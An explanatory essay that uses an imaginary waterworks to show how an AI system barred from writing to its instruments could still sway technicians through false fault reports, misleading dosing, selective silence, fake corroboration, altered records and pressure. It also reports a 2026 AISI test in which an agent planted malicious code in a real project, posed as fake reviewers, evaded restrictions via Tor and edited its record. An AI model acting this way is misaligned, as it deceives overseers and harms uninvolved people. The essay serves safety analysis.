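# How an AI system could influence the people who maintain its instruments, and how a specification could bound that influence

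## What does it mean to keep an AI system away from its own instruments?

People need to monitor an AI system that runs physical equipment, and they do much of this through instruments, which are the sensors, gauges, logs and tests they use to judge whether the system is safe. A system that could alter those instruments could look safe while doing harm. One precaution is to bar the system from touching them and to let only maintainers, who are people independent of the system, calibrate, repair, replace or switch them off. This idea combines a recent proposal for proving AI systems safe with a much older practice in banks and accounting departments, which avoid letting the person who handles the money also keep the books.

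### A proof that depends on a model

The proposal comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It argues that testing cannot give strong assurance, because testers who find no failure may have missed one. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of release. For systems that could do serious damage, the paper calls for a quantitative guarantee with its assumptions written down, closer to the certification of aircraft and nuclear plants.

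Three components produce the guarantee. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world, including the people in it. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification, given the world model. Finding such a proof may take enormous effort, but checking one is easy, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it.

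In the formal version, S is the set of states the world can be in, A the set of actions open to the AI system, and O the set of observations it can receive. The system follows a policy π, which picks each action (or a probability for each) from the record of past observations and actions. The world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

Given a state and an action, the model m returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes and what state the world enters next. It returns a set because some things about the world cannot honestly be given a single probability. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy π and model m a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the system never breaks some limit. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permissible range.

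A proof about ψ(π, m) is a proof about the model m. If the real plant behaves differently from the model, the proof is still correct mathematics, but it no longer describes the plant. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate how much model error weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification over n steps in the model should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a system that acts every ten minutes for a week, or 1,008 steps, an ε of one in ten thousand leaves a guarantee of about 90 per cent, and an ε of one in a thousand leaves about 36 per cent. They defend using a model despite this, because every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and a model at least lets other people inspect those beliefs.

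### The water and the number on the display

Dalrymple and colleagues list water supply among the infrastructure their approach might protect, and a waterworks is a convenient example. The plant here is imaginary, and its figures are illustrative except where they come from a regulation or a published method.

In this example, an AI system doses chlorine into drinking water and must keep the true concentration below 4 milligrams per litre (mg/L) at every moment. Chlorine controls microbes, but too much of it irritates the eyes and nose and upsets the stomach. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* cap it at 4.0 mg/L. The legal test is looser than the one in the example. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Maximum Residual Disinfectant Levels*, for instance, uses a running annual average, so a brief rise above 4 mg/L need not break the limit. The stricter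 version is easier to write as a specification and easier to follow.

An on-line analyser connected to the pipe continuously measures the chlorine concentration and displays it. The maintainers are technicians who draw a sample of water from a tap beside the analyser, test it with a handheld kit, and calibrate the analyser against the result. The AI system can read the analyser and set the dosing pump. It may also file a fault report to tell people that an instrument is defective, and this report could be true, mistaken or fabricated.

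Write c for the true concentration, r for the reading, and b for the calibration offset, a constant that the analyser adds to its raw measurement before displaying it. If the analyser is otherwise perfect,

r = c + b.

The specification concerns c, but the people at the plant see r, and the two are equal only when b is zero. If b is −1, a true value of 4.5 mg/L reads as 3.5, so the water is over the limit while the display shows it under. The same happens for every true value from 4 up to, but not including, 5.

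The formal definition allows for this, because m returns the observation and the state separately and the policy receives only the observation. So the water can go wrong even if the system is not devious. Suppose its policy is to hold the reading at 3.5, and somebody sets the offset to −1. Because the reading is now too low, the system will raise the dose until the water settles at 4.5. That is a breach, but the reading will still be 3.5.

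Even with a proof completed before the system starts, people still need readings once it is running. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and handing over to a trustworthy backup if any appear. At the waterworks, the model would include an assumption that the analyser is accurate to within some margin, and checking that assumption requires another measurement. The handheld kit can provide one, but it is also an instrument and needs checking against a solution of known strength. People can only compare a reading with another reading that they have better reason to trust.

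### When calibration and tampering are the same act

*Method 334.0* (Wendelken, Losh and Fair, 2009) sets out the EPA's procedure for analysers of this kind. Pennsylvania expects waterworks to follow it if they use handheld, benchtop or on-line analysers for compliance monitoring. At least once a week, an operator compares the analyser's reading with a test of a "grab sample", which is water taken by hand at the same point. The two results must agree to within 0.1 mg/L or 15 per cent, whichever is larger. If they do not, the operator first checks the analyser for faults such as a worn membrane or old reagents, then confirms that the grab sample test is accurate, and only then adjusts the analyser to match. The operator checks the adjusted analyser against another grab sample at once, and against one more after a day of operation.

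The method also requires that an analyser allow manual adjustment for calibration, so the plant cannot protect the reading by permanently locking the offset. An analyser that nobody could adjust would eventually drift, and its readings would stay wrong.

Tampering means changing an instrument so that its readings no longer track what it is meant to measure. On each of two afternoons at the plant, the analyser shows 4.5 mg/L and a technician lowers the offset by 1.

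| State of the analyser beforehand | True concentration (mg/L) | Reading before | Change to offset | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 1 mg/L too high | 3.5 | 4.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Reads correctly | 4.5 | 4.5 | −1 | 3.5 |

On each of these afternoons, the display shows the same numbers and the technician presses the same keys. The technician's intentions make no difference to the reading. The grab sample shows whether the analyser had been reading high, in which case the technician has repaired it, or had been correct. If it had been correct, the technician has made an unneeded intervention, a change to an instrument that was working, and the water is now over the limit while the display shows it within the limit.

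A grab sample taken under the EPA's method would reveal this particular error. At a true concentration of 4.5 mg/L, the 15 per cent tolerance is 0.675 mg/L. An error of 1 mg/L exceeds that, so the weekly comparison should catch the false offset within seven days, and the follow-up samples should catch it sooner. A smaller error, such as an offset of −0.6 mg/L, would go undetected because the display would show 3.9 mg/L, which is within the tolerance and under the limit. (The method covers concentrations from 0.2 to 4 mg/L, so using its tolerance at 4.5 mg/L goes slightly beyond its range.) The fall on the display would not trigger an early check either. Wendelken and colleagues call for an emergency sample when the analyser shows an unexpected change of 50 per cent or more, and a fall from 4.5 to 3.5 mg/L is only 22 per cent.

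Hardware that reveals tampering is of limited help here. Dalrymple and colleagues describe sensors that detect interference and respond by erasing their private keys, the secret codes a device uses to prove its identity. This is a good defence against a forced casing or a swapped component, but it isn't triggered when an authorised technician enters a new offset through the ordinary menu.

### Dividing the work

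A rule against tampering would therefore be hard to enforce, because anyone applying it would need to know the true concentration, which is what is in question. A rule about who may make changes is easier to enforce, since a plant can check a person's or a program's identity without knowing anything about the water. The same reasoning underlies separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no single party can complete it. The standard example is a cheque that needs two signatures.

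Computer scientists had a version of the idea by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder included "separation of privilege" among the design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The principle is that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people or organisations can hold the keys and a single accident or deception is then not enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. They also recommended "least privilege", under which each program and user has only the permissions the job requires.

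The accountants' version entered computer security through a 1987 paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, who compared military and commercial security policies. The paper prompted a workshop that October, which NIST covered in its *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. According to *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge summary of the argument, Clark and Wilson held that most businesses care less about keeping their data secret than about whether the data match reality. Someone can check a stock list, for example, by counting the stock. Firms keep the list accurate partly by making sure that no single person carries out a whole function.

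A chlorine reading is a similar record, but of water instead of stock. Separation of duties means that the AI system handles the water and people keep the record. The rule for instruments is that *the AI system never executes an action that writes to an instrument*. "Write" is used as in computer security, where permission to read something is separate from permission to change it. Writing to an instrument covers calibrating it, repairing it, replacing it and switching it off.

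Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time, makes the rule very short:

G ¬write

Here G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not", and *write* is true whenever the AI system writes to any instrument. This specification applies Dalrymple and colleagues' framework to the waterworks. They allow specifications in temporal logic but do not publish this one. It would probably count as Level 3, a hand-written statement of a limited and tractable property, on their scale from Level 0 (no specification) to Level 7 (everything humans might want, in every context).

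The chlorine limit, G (c < 4), has the same form as the no-write rule but takes far more work to establish, because proving that c stays below 4 requires a model of the pumps, the pipes and the chemistry. To establish the no-write rule, engineers can go through the commands available to the AI system and remove the ones that write to an instrument. The AI system can still control dosing, which only requires reading the analyser and commanding the pump.

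Whoever writes the rule still has to decide where an instrument ends. Wendelken and colleagues note that one common type of analyser is sensitive to acidity, flow and temperature, although its design usually compensates for them. An AI system that controls valves might be able to shift the reading by changing the flow past the sensor, without touching the offset. A careful version of the rule would count the sample line as part of the analyser. It would also require a check on every access, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommend, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when engineers are most tempted to suspend the usual restrictions.

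The AI system can still file fault reports. This is useful because it receives readings around the clock, while a technician may take a grab sample only once a week, so the system may well be the first to detect a slow drift. A fault report changes no setting on the analyser, so filing one complies with G ¬write. But the report goes to a person who can change settings, which gives the system an indirect route to the offset.

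## Why does the rule leave the maintainers exposed?

The no-write rule restricts only the AI system, but a change to the analyser can affect the safety of the water no matter who makes the change. The system can therefore always obey the rule and the water can still go over the limit.

### A breach in four permitted steps

Suppose again that the AI system's policy is to hold the reading at 3.5 mg/L. The analyser is accurate, so its offset b is zero. The system files a fault report falsely stating that the analyser reads 1 mg/L too high. A busy technician believes the report, lowers the offset by 1 mg/L, and leaves the grab sample until the next weekly check.

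| Step | Offset b | True concentration c (mg/L) | Reading r (mg/L) | Does the AI system write to an instrument? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system reads the analyser | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | No |
| The system files the false report | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | No |
| The technician lowers the offset | −1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | No |
| The system raises the dose until the reading returns to 3.5 | −1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | No |

The sequence satisfies G ¬write but violates G (c < 4) by the end. The system may read, report and dose, and the technician may calibrate, so both stayed within their permissions. The technician skipped the grab sample that the EPA's procedure requires before any adjustment, but that procedure governs technicians, and a proof about the AI system's commands does not cover it.

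If b′ is the offset a moment later, then

b′ = b + w + u,

where w is any change the AI system makes and u is any change a technician makes. The rule forces w to be zero. It leaves u open, and u depends on what the technician believes, which depends partly on the report. Engineers who prove that w is always zero have settled who can change the offset, but they have not settled its value.

A fabricated report and a mistaken one have the same effect on the water. The system can also influence maintainers without making a false statement. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change a person's decisions even when every disclosed fact is true.

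Because the system controls the dose, it could mislead a technician without sending a message. Wendelken and colleagues specify that a grab sample used for calibration must be taken at the same point and time as the reading. Suppose a technician draws a sample at 2.5 mg/L, tests it, and notes the analyser's reading ten minutes later, after the system has raised the concentration to 3.5 mg/L. The analyser seems to read 1 mg/L high, so the technician wrongly adjusts it. A second sample, taken at the same time as the reading, would expose the mistake.

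### Permission, authority and the confused deputy

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) has terms for this gap. A program's "permission" is what it may do directly to an object, and its "authority" is the effects it can cause, directly or through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, even though his permissions haven't changed. Miller and Shapiro remark that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. G ¬write limits only permission, so the AI system at the waterworks may not write to the analyser but still has some authority over the offset.

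They also describe two ways to bound authority. The first looks only at the arrangement of permissions, meaning who can send messages to whom and who can change what. It is cautious but imprecise. If no path connects two parties, neither can affect the other, but if a path exists, the analyst learns only that one might affect the other. At the waterworks, a path runs from the AI system through the technician to the offset, so this method can't rule out that the AI system affects the offset. The second way gives a tighter bound, but the analyst has to know how the party in the middle behaves. Engineers can learn how a small program behaves by reading its code, but a technician has no code to read and may behave differently at the end of a night shift.

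*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of an intermediary misusing its authority. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so the staff gave it a licence to write files in the directory that held the statistics, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing information, using a permission the user did not have. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not keep them separate. Its code was correct when written and became wrong only when the licence was added.

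*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) reduces this to four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. Recent work on AI usually treats an AI agent as the deputy. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a person asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one message in the inbox contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent, whose valid credentials let it carry out the request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks another agent that has it. The second agent takes the request as legitimate. At the waterworks, however, the AI system is the user and the technician is the deputy.

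If a fault report counts as a request, all four conditions hold in the waterworks sequence, but they would also hold if the report were true. The AI system would still lack permission to change the offset, and the technician, who has that permission, would still be acting because of the report. A ban on everything that fits the definition would therefore rule out useful repairs as well as harmful ones.

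Hardy's remedy would not work well here either. He proposed that a user must hand the compiler a "capability", which both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for it, so the trick would fail. This works because the compiler was meant to use the user's authority when writing the user's output. A technician who calibrates an analyser is meant to use their own authority, and their mistake is about the analyser rather than about whose authority to use. If technicians acted only on reports from parties who could have changed the offset themselves, they would have to ignore every report from the AI system.

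### Maintainers who know and maintainers who do not

Clark and Wilson wrote in 1987 that the accountants' version of separation of duties is effective except when employees collude, and that auditors therefore certify a company's systems on the assumption that nobody has colluded. Clark and Wilson thought this assumption less risky than it sounds, because the method had worked well against fraud in practice. Official policies recognise the same limit. Hawaii ETS's *Segregation of Duties* (2018), a policy from the state's technology office, describes the aim as preventing "malicious activity without collusion".

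A technician colludes only if they know that the analyser is right and change the offset anyway, perhaps for money. A deceived technician makes the same change to fix an analyser they believe is wrong. Both leave the offset at −1, but an employer needs different measures to prevent collusion and deception.

A doctoral dissertation, *Effect of separation of duties on firm costs and employee incentives*, models employees who weigh the benefits of misappropriating a firm's assets against the costs of fraud and of collusion. In a simple version of that calculation, an employee colludes if

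g > pf + k,

where g is the gain, p the chance of being caught, f the penalty and k the cost of arranging the collusion. Sanctions raise f, audits raise p, and rotating staff raises k because the conspirators have to keep finding new partners. Background checks help an employer avoid hiring people who are likely to find g tempting.

The deceived technician expects no illicit gain and doesn't think they are doing anything that carries a penalty, so a larger f has little effect on them. A background check would find nothing wrong, and a conscientious technician might even respond to a false report faster than a lazy technician would. Penalties can still help if they apply to skipping the grab sample, because the technician knows whether they have taken one. But penalties may also make a technician who discovers the error reluctant to admit it.

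On the other hand, deception should be easier than collusion to discover afterwards, because a deceived technician has no reason to falsify the next grab sample, as a colluding one could, and will probably be alarmed when it disagrees with the display. The weekly comparison therefore protects better against deception than against collusion, as long as the technician does it properly and the error exceeds the tolerance.

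Criminal law also covers people who act through others. Under the United States Code's *Principals* (2011), a person who wilfully causes an act that would be an offence if they performed it directly is punishable as if they had done so. According to the accompanying notes, this includes someone who deliberately leaves the final act to an "innocent agent". In an appeal published by FindLaw, a Mr McGee argued that his conviction for causing another person to possess PCP was invalid because the woman carrying it did not know what it was. The court disagreed because the law required the government to prove his state of mind. The threat of punishment therefore falls on the deceiver, who can respond to it. A prison sentence has no obvious equivalent for a dosing controller, so at the waterworks more of the burden falls on the technician and the specification.

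### The cost of ignoring the reports

The plant could remove the route by telling technicians to ignore everything the AI system reports. But it would lose its earliest warning of many real faults. An analyser that failed just after a weekly comparison could give the system wrong readings for about a thousand dosing decisions before the next comparison. The system can help detect faults by checking the readings against its own dosing. If it raises the dose and the reading stays flat, either the pump or the analyser is probably broken.

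An accident at the Buncefield oil depot in England, which did not involve AI, shows how much damage a bad gauge can cause. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912. According to *Buncefield*, a report by Britain's regulator for major industrial hazards (the COMAH Competent Authority), the tank had a gauge for employees to watch and an independent switch meant to stop the filling automatically if the level rose too high. The gauge stuck, the switch did not work, and the tank overflowed. The explosion that followed started what the explosion-safety company Gexcon describes as the largest peacetime fire seen in the UK.

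The gauge had already stuck 14 times in less than four months, and staff had logged only some of these failures. Howard (2013) writes in *The Buncefield Incident* that the gauge was working each time the maintenance engineer left, so the problem appeared to be solved, and then it stuck again. Nobody identified the underlying fault, and nobody seems to have considered replacing the gauge's servo head, its motorised mechanism. Software could spot a level reading that stays flat while petrol is pouring in, and a persistent automatic report might have been valuable at Buncefield. A plant that ignores such reports protects itself from false ones but accepts more failures of this kind.

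### What the separation still gains

Barring the AI system from changing the offset directly helps even if it can get a technician to make the change. With write access, the system could set b to −1 in a single command. Under separation of duties, it needs a person to agree, which creates a delay, a record of the request, a second judgement and a chance that the person will refuse.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge when, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. A human maintainer, who looks after the project and approves changes to it, had to accept the code first. The agent created fake identities to press for approval. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026), one of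 them claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for the review. The maintainer refused to accept the code.

The episode lasted 34.5 hours, whereas an agent with permission to change the project could have inserted the code at once. During that time, the agent used the anonymity network Tor to get around some restrictions. AISI's security staff noticed the traffic and stopped all the test runs within an hour of the alert. The written record was less dependable, because after someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. At the waterworks, the file of past fault reports should therefore count as an instrument, so that the AI system can add reports but not revise old ones.

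The evidence is limited because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safety filters, and because some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within its intended scope. The harmful behaviour appeared in 10 of 122 runs, and AISI does not know how likely it is elsewhere. Human review succeeded, but AISI judged that in several cases it only narrowly did so, and that success depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

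The grab sample gives the technician at the waterworks an advantage because it provides evidence from outside the AI system. But it is only as good as the handheld kit, and Iowa DNR (2024), the state's environmental regulator, asks for the grab-sample method to be checked against a standard only once a quarter. A technician may also skip the sample, as in the sequence above, or take it at the wrong moment.

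Let q be the probability that a false report ends in a wrong offset. With direct write access, the system would need no report and would succeed every time. With separation, if the system files n false reports and each has the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one wrong offset is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose technicians resist 98 per cent of false reports, so that q is 0.02. One false report a week for a year would then have about a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one wrong offset. This calculation assumes that the reports are independent, which real reports would not be. Technicians who catch one false report will probably trust the next one less, which lowers q, while a system that varies its wording and keeps the wording that works could raise q. The remaining risk depends on how often delay, records, second judgements and refusals fail together, and G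 ¬write sets no limit on that.

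## How could a system move a maintainer, and has any system tried?

Technicians change an offset because of what they believe about the analyser, or because they have a reason to change it regardless of what they believe. The AI system at the waterworks can affect both through at least six routes, and a real attempt might combine several. The routes below are specific to the imaginary plant and do not come from a published classification.

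Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the analyser is faulty in 2 per cent of weeks. The system reports 90 per cent of real faults and mistakenly reports a fault in 1 per cent of the weeks when the analyser is sound. Over 10,000 weeks, it makes 180 correct reports and 98 mistaken ones. A technician who knows this record should think that any one report has about a 65 per cent chance of being right.

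### A fabricated fault report

The technician sees a message that names an instrument and a symptom, believes that the instrument is defective, and repairs, recalibrates or disconnects it. This route requires a false statement, and it works because a fabricated report looks like an honest one, so the technician gives it the same 65 per cent confidence. If the system added 300 fabricated reports over the same 10,000 weeks, the confidence warranted by a report would fall to about 31 per cent, but the technician would learn this only by checking.

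The system's wording can also affect which fix the maintainer chooses. A maintainer who is told "the analyser reads high" may lower the offset, while one who is told "the analyser is failing" may take it out of service, which removes the reading entirely.

Criminals do something similar in a trick that security companies call ClickFix. A web page shows a fake error message with instructions for fixing the visitor's computer, and following them installs malware. The criminals don't have to break in, because the owner already has permission to change the computer and makes the change for them.

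### Plant behaviour that misleads

A system that controls the dose can mislead a technician without sending any message, as it did in the earlier example by raising the dose between the grab sample and the reading. It can also lead the technician to stop trusting an alarm, such as one that calls for an emergency grab sample when the reading changes by 50 per cent or more. Suppose the system lets the concentration drop from 3 mg/L to 1.4 mg/L every few nights. Each time, the technician gets up, takes a sample and finds the analyser working correctly.

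The water really did change, so nobody has told the technician anything false. But after enough of these nights, the technician will probably believe that the alarm means little, and will answer it late, raise its threshold or mute it. If such alarms occur in 30 per cent of the weeks when the analyser is working and 90 per cent of the weeks when it is faulty, there will be 2,940 false alarms to 180 real ones, so an alarm has about a 6 per cent chance of indicating a fault. The technician is right to doubt any single alarm, but will miss real faults by ignoring them all.

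A badly tuned dosing program would produce the same swings, so a run of pointless alarms is not evidence that the system meant to cause them.

### Silence about a real fault

Here the technician sees nothing, believes the analyser is sound and leaves it alone. People who expect reports learn something from not getting one. In the example, 9,722 of the 10,000 weeks pass without a report, and the analyser is faulty in only 20 of those, so a quiet week lowers the chance of a fault from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. If the system stops reporting faults, the chance after a quiet week returns to 2 per cent, but the technician doesn't know that anything has changed and still assumes it is about 0.2 per cent.

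The system can do this without making a false statement, and reporting only some faults may work better than reporting none. Suppose the plant has ten analysers, five reading 0.5 mg/L too high and five reading 0.5 mg/L too low, and managers judge the system by how rarely a reading exceeds 4 mg/L. The system reports only the five that read high, and the technicians repair them. All five reports are true and all five repairs are necessary, so an auditor who counted unneeded interventions would find none. But the average error across the plant has moved from zero to −0.25 mg/L, so the displays now understate the chlorine on average.

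### False corroboration

A cautious technician may wait for a second opinion. If a second source had the same error rates as the system and made its mistakes independently, both would report a fault in about 162 of the 200 faulty weeks, but in only about one of the 9,800 sound weeks. Two matching reports of a fault would then be right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the second source repeats the first, the figure stays at 65 per cent.

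The technician sees two sources agree, becomes almost certain, and may skip the grab sample. The system could supply the second source itself, for example by sending a message in the manufacturer's name, which would mean falsely stating who sent it. The same mistake can happen without deception if two monitoring programs use the same data and produce the same wrong result, while the technician assumes they are independent.

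### Altered records, manuals and tools

A technician who does take a grab sample relies on the handheld kit, whose accuracy depends on a standard solution and a record of that solution's strength. Suppose the plant's stock file gives the strength as 3 mg/L when it is really 4. The kit correctly reads 4, so the technician adjusts it down by 1, and every later grab sample reads 1 mg/L low. At a true concentration of 4.5 mg/L, the analyser shows 4.5 and the kit shows 3.5. The technician believes the kit and lowers the analyser's offset by 1.

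This requires a false statement, but the statement is a number in a file, which the system never has to send to anyone. G ¬write stops the system from changing that file only if the people who wrote the rule thought of a stock list as part of an instrument.

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, falsified the plant's readings. While it changed how the centrifuges ran, it showed the operators values it had recorded during normal operation, so they had no reason to step in. The no-write rule would forbid this if the operators' screens count as instruments.

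### Pressure, inducement and trust

Pressure can change what technicians do without changing what they believe. A technician who sees repeated requests, a deadline, or a reminder that dosing will stop until someone clears the fault might adjust the analyser despite doubts. All of these messages could be true. Inducement works similarly. A system that also schedules work could give easier jobs to technicians who close its reports without asking questions.

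A system can change a technician's beliefs by building trust through accurate reports. If it made mistakes in only 0.1 per cent of sound weeks, there would be about 10 mistaken reports for every 180 correct ones, and a technician could justifiably give a new report a 95 per cent chance of being right. A technician who has confirmed a hundred reports in a row may stop taking samples. After that, a single false report, whether deliberate or mistaken, is enough to produce a wrong offset.

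The attack on XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems include, relied on both gaining the maintainer's trust and pressuring him. From 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan submitted useful changes. In 2022, other accounts complained that the maintainer was too slow and urged him to share control. Many investigators suspect that the same people ran all the accounts. The maintainer gave Jia Tan authority to publish releases, and two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers that ran them. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it while investigating why his logins had slowed.

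### The attempt on a software maintainer

People carried out the ClickFix, Stuxnet and XZ Utils attacks. The best-documented attempt by an AI system, mentioned earlier, targeted the maintainer of a public software project during AISI's tests of July 2026.

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, asking each agent to break into a simulated network. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35.

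That is 21 per cent of runs against 3 per cent, but the comparison is weak. AISI has not established that the two models faced matching conditions (The Hacker News, *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing*, 2026). The models also did different things. According to Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, GPT-5.6 Sol put a malicious server online and broke into an account that another AI agent had created. Neither action involves persuading a person. Most of the 19 actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent, so the evidence about moving a maintainer comes largely from one run.

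Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of that run. The agent's instructions mistakenly put the intended path into the network off limits. After trying approaches within the rules and failing, the agent noticed that a machine in the simulated network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It wrongly concluded that it should plant malicious code in a particular GitHub project for the machine to download. The project belonged to people who had nothing to do with the test.

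The maintainer first saw what looked like help from a stranger. The Hacker News reports that the proposed change contained a working bug fix alongside the malicious code. The agent also posted a bug report falsely claiming that the app crashed on startup. This was much like the fabricated fault report at the waterworks, except that it contained hidden instructions meant for AI coding assistants and not for the maintainer. Willison (2026) reproduces part of the bug report from AISI's technical account.

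A member of the public became suspicious, tested the code in isolation and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent denied this and then posted its fake review. A summary of the agent's reasoning, which Willison also reproduces, shows that it deliberately wrote the review to read as independent feedback. The agent emailed both maintainers under invented identities, and Thubron reports that it signed one bug report in Danish to convince a Danish-speaking maintainer. It also left a fake automated message telling other AI agents that the change had approval. The maintainer refused the change, and the agent was still pressing for it when it ran out of its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process.

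The agent therefore used four of the six routes: a fabricated report, false corroboration, altered records, and pressure with some attempt to win trust. It could not use the other two because it had no plant to manipulate and nobody was relying on it to report faults.

Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* calls these the first reported cases of AI systems autonomously deceiving real people through social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic later disclosed another case, on 9 October 2026, in which a Claude model under test made up information about an unsolved killing and sent it to the Philadelphia police through their tip form. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". This case is closer to the waterworks than the GitHub case is in one respect, because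 the model sent a false report through an official channel to people whose job includes acting on such reports.

### How much the test conditions explain

AISI's tests combined open internet access, disabled filters and some faulty instructions, and nobody had specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this position attacked real targets. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this and similar incidents at AI companies was a lack of monitoring. In the same article, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice".

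AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most testing around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

These conditions explain how the agent could reach real people, but they explain less well why it deceived them. AISI never told it to, and agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the model was not pursuing goals of its own and stayed focused on the task throughout, which would make deceiving the maintainer a means of finishing the task.

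It is harder to say what the agent took to be real. Obsolete reports that the agent at first ruled out one method because it would cause real-world harm, then wavered over whether it was in a simulation. It eventually concluded that the consequences were "genuine" because it was on the real GitHub, and continued the attack. But AISI said in August that its evidence on this question was mixed, and a model can write that something is real and soon afterwards treat it as part of the exercise.

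### Replaying the attack

On 23 October 2026, Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations of this question. AISI (2026) examined how much, if at all, alignment failures had contributed. A model is aligned if it reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Both teams restarted the model from points in the original transcript, without real internet access, and changed what it had been told.

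Bot Mutiny and Infobae report the same results from Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5.

| Where the replay began | Change to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack | Its earlier reasoning now noted that its actions might harm real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| During the attack | None | Stopped of its own accord in 2% |
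| During the attack | Evidence added that the developers were real | Stopped of its own accord in 5% |

A warning made a large difference if given before the attack but almost none if given during it. Anthropic calls this "momentum" and says that after several steps, the model had become convinced from its own progress notes that the approach was sound.

Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, also gives the 83 per cent figure and reports that three other models began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of replays. Bot Mutiny identifies these as newer Anthropic models: Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model. Anthropic acknowledges that making the other models continue a different model's transcript weakens the comparison. A Claude model simulated the responses of websites and tools, and language models classified the results, which Anthropic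 could not fully check by hand.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) started later in the run, when the model was about to submit its malicious code. They made up to 16 edits to the summary of past work that a model relies on when a task becomes too long for its memory. The edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the model was on the real internet. In some trials, the researchers let the model continue for up to 50 turns. In others, they asked it directly whether attacking would be within the test's scope and whether it would harm a real person.

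After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. It usually refrained only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of those 25 samples.

The gap between Anthropic's 13 per cent and AISI's 100 per cent is most likely due to timing. Anthropic's warning came before the model had committed to the attack, while AISI's came after the model had made a plan and was about to carry it out. This fits the idea of momentum, but the two teams also edited different texts and ran different simulations.

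The starting point may also explain why Mythos 5.1 did well in Anthropic's replays but often attacked in AISI's. Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models, including two from OpenAI, and found that all but Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

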